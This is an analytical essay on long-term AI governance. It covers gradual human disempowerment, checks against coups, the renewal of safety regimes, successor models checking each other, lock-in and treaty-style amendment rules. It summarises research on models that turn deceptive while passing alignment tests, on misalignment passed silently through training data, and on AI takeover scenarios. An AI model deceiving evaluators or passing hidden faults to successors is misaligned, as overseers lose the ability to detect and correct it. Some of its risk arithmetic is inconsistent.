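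*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system follows the instructions it is given. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Employers pay workers, whose spending then helps determine what the economy produces. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even dictators must avoid provoking too many of them. Harmful ideas have also tended to disappear when they destroyed the communities that held them.

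AI could weaken all these limits at once. Companies would replace workers with AI to stay competitive, and young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to master. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages might become like some oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. AI could also create and spread ideas without relying on people.

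Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another could backfire. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, but they would have lost their economic leverage over the government, which could threaten to stop the payments.

Economic growth could hide the loss for a long time. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of income fell from 100 to 20 per cent, their total income would double. But if land prices also rose tenfold, that income would buy only a fifth as much land as before. People could therefore feel richer while losing access to scarce things they need, such as land and energy.

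### Whether aligned AI would protect people's share

The strongest reply is that people could own aligned AI that competes on their behalf. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* starts with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99. Suppose the people form 99 groups, and each can gain influence just as well as the unaligned AI can. All 100 parties are then in the same position, so each can expect an equal share, and people should keep about 99 per cent of the total. The argument, which Christiano takes from Jessica Taylor, is called strategy-stealing because each group could copy whatever strategy worked for the AI.

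The same reasoning applies to the Production Web. A company with aligned AI could automate as fully and trade as quickly as its competitors and still use its profits the way its shareholders wanted. Replacing human workers would not by itself transfer wealth from people to machines.

The argument requires aligned AI to be about as effective as unaligned AI. If people's resources grew by 9 per cent a year and the unaligned AI's by 10, the unaligned AI would need about 500 years to catch up from 1 per cent. If people's resources grew by 5 per cent, it would need about 99 years. Safety measures that slow growth slightly are therefore tolerable for a long time, but measures that slow it a lot are not.

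People would also have to use their AI to preserve their influence. They might instead spend their resources, be persuaded to give them up, or hand them to an unaligned system that seemed like a good investment. People are also more physically vulnerable than software because they need food and clean air. An AI that didn't need these things could threaten to destroy them, and people could not copy that strategy.

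Even if every condition held, the argument would protect humanity's total share but not its distribution among people. Ten people could own all of the 99 per cent. Someone who owned no shares and could no longer sell their labour would have to rely on the owners' goodwill or on the law. The strategy-stealing argument is a good answer to the fear that machines will slowly displace humanity, but not to the bad principal problem.

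*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions how certain the decline is, objecting that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed many people, those people would keep some leverage. This objection is weaker once several developers have advanced AI, because much of the necessary progress would already have happened.

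Political institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and remained one afterwards, so a government can get part of its income from natural resources without ignoring its citizens. This suggests securing people's rights and ownership while their work is still valuable. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the loss of human influence as it happens, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, which is a reason to start measuring early.

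### Practical checks on the powerful

The simplest protection against a coup is to divide authority over the strongest systems. Developers could require approval from three of five people before anyone changed a model's rules, removed its refusals or connected it to weapons. The five might come from the company's board, its security team, a regulator, a court and an outside evaluator, so that no one person could dismiss a majority of them. Any one of them should be able to suspend a dangerous use, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a coup.

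The systems themselves could also refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should obey the law even when their principals want them to break it. Otherwise they could become "AI henchmen", loyal to their principals but with no regard for the law. A law-following system would refuse to break into a competitor's network or to help illegally cancel an election. Some developers would not want this limit, so lawmakers would have to require it, and auditors would need to check every version, including internal ones.

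An AI that obeys the law offers less protection against someone who controls the law. A president could outlaw opposition by decree and tell the AI to enforce the decree. The AI would need to recognise limits on the president's authority and refer a disputed order to an independent court. Law also gives little protection between countries, because a cyberattack may be legal in the country that orders it and illegal in the country it targets. Preventing those attacks would require a treaty and AI systems built to comply with it.

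Executives' use of AI should leave a record that they cannot alter. Suppose an executive sends a model 4,000 requests in a year, 40 of which help with a plot. An outside reviewer who read a random 5 per cent would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 40, provided that the executive could not predict which requests would be read. The reviewer would probably miss a single dangerous request, so the most sensitive actions, such as changing a model's training or using a version that does not refuse requests, need individual review.

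Monitoring can become a tool for seizing power, since an agency that could read everyone's conversations with AI could identify journalists' sources and political opponents. The FBI began watching Martin Luther King over suspected communist links, then used recordings of his private life to try to discredit him. Monitors should therefore see only the information they need to enforce a particular rule. An inspector checking the size of a training run doesn't need to read customers' messages, and one checking for a coup can focus on the few people able to change the strongest systems. The monitoring body should log every search of its records, and an outside court or legislature should be able to read the log.

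## Keeping the arrangement working for decades

These checks have to keep working for as long as anyone holds dangerous AI, and even a check that rarely fails will probably fail at some point over several decades. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a catastrophic lapse, such as losing control of a system. The chance of at least one lapse in 20 years is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If instead each developer's yearly chance halves every year, the chances add up to no more than 2 per cent per developer (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), or about 10 per cent for all five, however long the arrangement lasts.

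| Each developer's yearly chance of a lapse | At least one lapse in 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year | 36% | 39% |
| Starts at 1% and halves each year | 10% | 10% |

The risk could fall if developers learned from near misses, if defences improved faster than attacks, or if AI progress slowed and fewer unfamiliar systems appeared. It could rise if new generations of AI arrived faster than anyone learned to test them, or if boards cut safety budgets because years had passed without a serious incident.

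Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of which of these is happening. Five developers that each have a 1 per cent yearly risk still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 95 per cent if the risk were ten times lower. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If there were 100 serious near misses for every catastrophe, the five developers would have about five a year, and a fall to one a year would be noticeable fairly soon. Fewer reports could also mean that staff had stopped looking. Inspectors can check this by planting faults, as they would to test a monitor. If staff find as many planted faults as before but report fewer real ones, the risk is probably falling.

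### Five renewal tasks

Renewal starts with testing the alignment of every new generation of models. The tests have to change too, because developers keep the models that pass them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats models as a population that passes on training data and design features, and in which models survive according to their results on alignment tests. Most of the simulated strategies ended in deceptive models that scored well but had poor underlying values. No single countermeasure prevented this without badly reducing performance, though a combination worked better. Real models are far more complicated, so the simulation shows how selection could go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it would. Developers are neglecting this task if they rely on an older model's results for a new one, or if they keep using the same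 test while every model passes it.

Regulators need to replace triggers that have stopped working. Compute thresholds weaken as algorithms improve, and triggers based on test scores stop being useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years on SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing software. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, they went from about 20 per cent to near the maximum in fifteen months. A trigger can also be set beyond what anyone can measure. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, so it could not have used the same tests to apply a rule about 40-hour tasks. A trigger needs attention if it has not gone off through several generations of stronger systems, or if it goes off so often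 that staff routinely waive it.

New developers have to be able to join. Suppose five members each have a 1 per cent chance of a lapse each year, and one outsider has a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the six lapses is then almost 10 per cent a year. If joining cut the outsider's risk to 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 6 per cent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers only those states that tested a weapon before 1967. India and Pakistan could therefore join only by giving up their weapons, and both remain outside. An AI agreement should instead admit any developer that passes the same inspections as the founders. If outsiders own a growing share of the strongest models, the members are neglecting admissions.

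After a merger, the new owner should take on the old developer's duties along with its chips, records and model weights. Bankruptcy needs similar rules, because creditors will want to sell the weights. Exits are harder to manage, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. It lets a state withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Penalties that apply only to members will not deter a developer that plans to leave, so some duties should outlast membership. For example, a developer could be required to admit inspectors for a year after leaving and to stop using any chips or methods it received as a member. If nobody knows where every copy of a former member's weights is, its departure has not been handled properly.

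Finally, members need to rehearse their responses. If five organisations must act in turn and each does so correctly 95 per cent of the time, the response works 77 per cent of the time. A drill should test what Anthropic says a credible pause must specify, which is what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It is a warning sign if everyone knows about the drills beforehand and they always succeed, or if response times lengthen from one drill to the next.

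### When each generation checks the next

AI systems increasingly build and check their successors. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes. When the company tried the reviewer on older code, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would still have missed most of the bugs behind these incidents.

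A model with an undetected fault can pass it to its successor, then fail to notice it when checking the successor's work. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound this way until people lose control, though it also thinks well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed.

Suppose each hand-over has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a hidden fault that every later generation inherits. After ten hand-overs, the chance that the current model is faulty is about 18 per cent. An independent check that caught 80 per cent of old and new faults at each hand-over would keep that chance at about 0.5 per cent. If the 20 per cent it missed were always the same kinds of fault, the chance would reach about 4 per cent after ten hand-overs and keep growing.

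*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a fault can pass unnoticed from one model to another. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. This "teacher" then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of well-behaved teachers. In another experiment, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent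 for the controls.

Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers that train all of a model's weights have less to worry about. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical proof doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single very small training step and doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a full training run. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's trait, so testing a new model only for its predecessor's known fault may not be enough.

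Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed only between models that started from the same or closely matched weights. They suggest that safety tests may need to examine where a model and its training data came from. Developers could keep a record of which models wrote, filtered and checked the data for each new system. They could also have a rival's model do some of this work, since it would probably have started from different weights. Access to rivals' models is an advantage of having several developers, and mergers would reduce it.

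Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more hopeful possibility, a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AI systems trusted with this work are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors will do the same, so small initial flaws would shrink with each generation. The first systems must not be plotting against people, and they must do honest, competent work on questions whose answers nobody can easily check. The post estimates that systems that start out good enough would probably succeed (perhaps more than 90 per cent of the time) with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But building such systems is most of the problem, and the post acknowledges that it may be very hard. Staying in the basin could also take anywhere from negligible effort to ten times the effort of improving the systems' abilities.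 If it takes a lot, developers in a close race would be tempted to skip the work.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. An experiment by Anthropic shows the promise and limits of this approach. Its AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

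### How an arrangement could become permanent

If hand-overs worked perfectly, members would face the opposite danger of an arrangement that nobody could change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

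The argument starts with preserving the institution's goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind that understood the institution's purpose, and consult it about new cases. Keeping several copies and correcting each to match the majority would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next repair, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 repairs, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

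The institution must also keep following those goals. Human officials have their own ambitions and eventually die, whereas aligned AI systems could do all the essential work indefinitely. This requires solving only an easy version of the alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods. But an AI system's goals may shift as it keeps learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for important decisions, giving several copies the evidence in different orders, and having less-informed copies supervise the experienced ones. An institution that still feared drift could ban the research or philosophy that might cause it.

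Finally, the institution has to resist outsiders. Assuming it begins with unchallenged military and economic power, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction or a rival power. Past regimes have ended because of foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and internal revolt. A world institution run by AI would have no foreign enemies or ageing leaders, its essential staff would not rebel, and its lead would be too large for a new invention to overturn.

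Finnveden and colleagues consider the premises about storage and outsiders solid and the one about stable goals less certain. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that a more divided one would survive.

Several developers and governments could create such an institution without any one of them conquering the others. If most of the world's powers agreed on a compromise, they could build AI systems to enforce it and give those systems the means to defend it. This would make their promises credible, but it could also make a hasty compromise permanent.

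Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start by planning for a few decades and gradually become more stable, so nobody would have to choose permanence all at once. If the chance of settling into rules that nobody could later change were 0.5 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would reach 63 per cent after 200 years.

### Rules that can change without decaying

An agreement that is too easy to change will lose its precautions whenever they become inconvenient, but making it too hard to change may preserve its founders' mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to let an institution change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Forethought, a research group, worries about AI systems locking in the moral beliefs of people alive now, and would rather hand over control to systems that keep reflecting and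 act on their conclusions. But such a system could also conclude that it should drop a safety rule. It would be safer to let these systems propose changes and have people vote on them.

Members can keep an agreement open to change with sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and supermajority votes. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless members renew it, so obsolete rules don't stay in force through neglect. It also lets one unwilling member end a good rule by doing nothing. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

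The NPT has had no end date since 1995, but its parties normally review it every five years. In May 2026 the review conference failed to agree on a final document, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press attributed the failure to differences over nuclear disarmament (*NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026), while Goodman attributed it to a deadlock over Iran (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Geo News reported that negotiators had already removed a direct call for talks to replace New START and expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme from the draft (*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). In November, Khotcholava found that divisions remained over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

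The NPT remains in force, though experts quoted by Geo News think it has lost legitimacy. A failed review therefore did much less immediate damage than a failed renewal. But the NPT also shows how easily a review can lose the ability to change anything. The final document needs unanimous approval, and Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) reports 191 member states. Even if each had an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing, they would all agree only about 15 per cent of the time.

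A supermajority rule avoids giving every member a veto. Suppose each of five members has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a good change and a 20 per cent chance of supporting a bad one.

| Votes needed | A good change passes | A bad change passes | A bad change passes at least once in 20 yearly votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% | 70% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

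Requiring four votes out of five to loosen a precaution seems reasonable. Three votes could be enough to tighten one for six months, after which the change would lapse unless a fourth member agreed to keep it. Real members' votes would be less independent than the votes considered here, especially if the members faced the same commercial pressure.

The reviews would also have to be much more frequent than the NPT's, whose next cycle ends in 2031. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years. Members could hold a review before each new generation of models instead of on a fixed schedule.

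What happens when a review fails may matter more than how often reviews take place. Basic duties, such as protecting weights and admitting inspectors, should continue without an end date. Numerical limits could expire, with a cautious rule taking over if members cannot agree on new ones, such as a ban on training any system larger than the largest already approved. Members that wanted to train larger systems would then have a reason to negotiate. Members should also be able to change the voting rules by a large majority, because the founders may have got those wrong too.

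### Candidate end states

A lasting multipolar order would keep several independent developers under common rules, much as in Karnofsky's third phase. They could inspect each other, check each other's models for inherited faults and resist a member that tried to take over. This order also leaves the most room to correct mistakes. Its weakness is that risk accumulates across several developers, and it may lose one of its best tools, control over chips. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the GPT-4 period, discusses chip controls as a temporary measure. According to the interview's summary, they have perhaps a decade or two before home computers can train dangerous systems. After that, governments might have to rely on superior AI to watch for attacks and stop them, in a standoff too fast for people to follow. Heim, a compute governance researcher, and his host thought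 this might be the best option available, but found it more frightening than reassuring. Heim also suggested that defence might turn out to be less automated.

A merged project would put the developers under joint control and end the race between them. If it had the same 1 per cent yearly risk of a lapse as each of the five separate developers, the chance of a lapse in 20 years would fall from 63 to 18 per cent. Its risk would be lower than that of the five combined as long as it stayed below about 4.9 per cent a year. But one hidden fault could spread to all its systems, and whoever controlled it would have no rival of similar power. Several governments would need to share control, and the project should maintain at least two separately built families of models that could check each other. Heim mentions a less drastic option, an international "compute bank" that would own the largest data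 centres and give developers access on agreed terms. The developers would stay independent, but none could secretly start a very large training run on the bank's chips.

A world authority could go further and enforce the rules on every country, including those that never joined. It could prevent wars between states with advanced AI and stop hidden projects that a voluntary agreement could not. Finnveden and colleagues note that world government became technologically feasible only recently, so its absence so far is only weak evidence that it will never exist. But a world authority with aligned AI would closely resemble the institution in their argument, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Governments that created one could limit its powers to a few dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and unregistered large training runs, and leave each country in charge of everything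 else.

A good reason to begin with several independent developers is that they could later merge or accept a world authority, whereas a world authority that became harmful might never give up its power. Members should reconsider this arrangement if near misses and tests with planted faults show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is not falling. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over 20 more years would be about 18 per cent.
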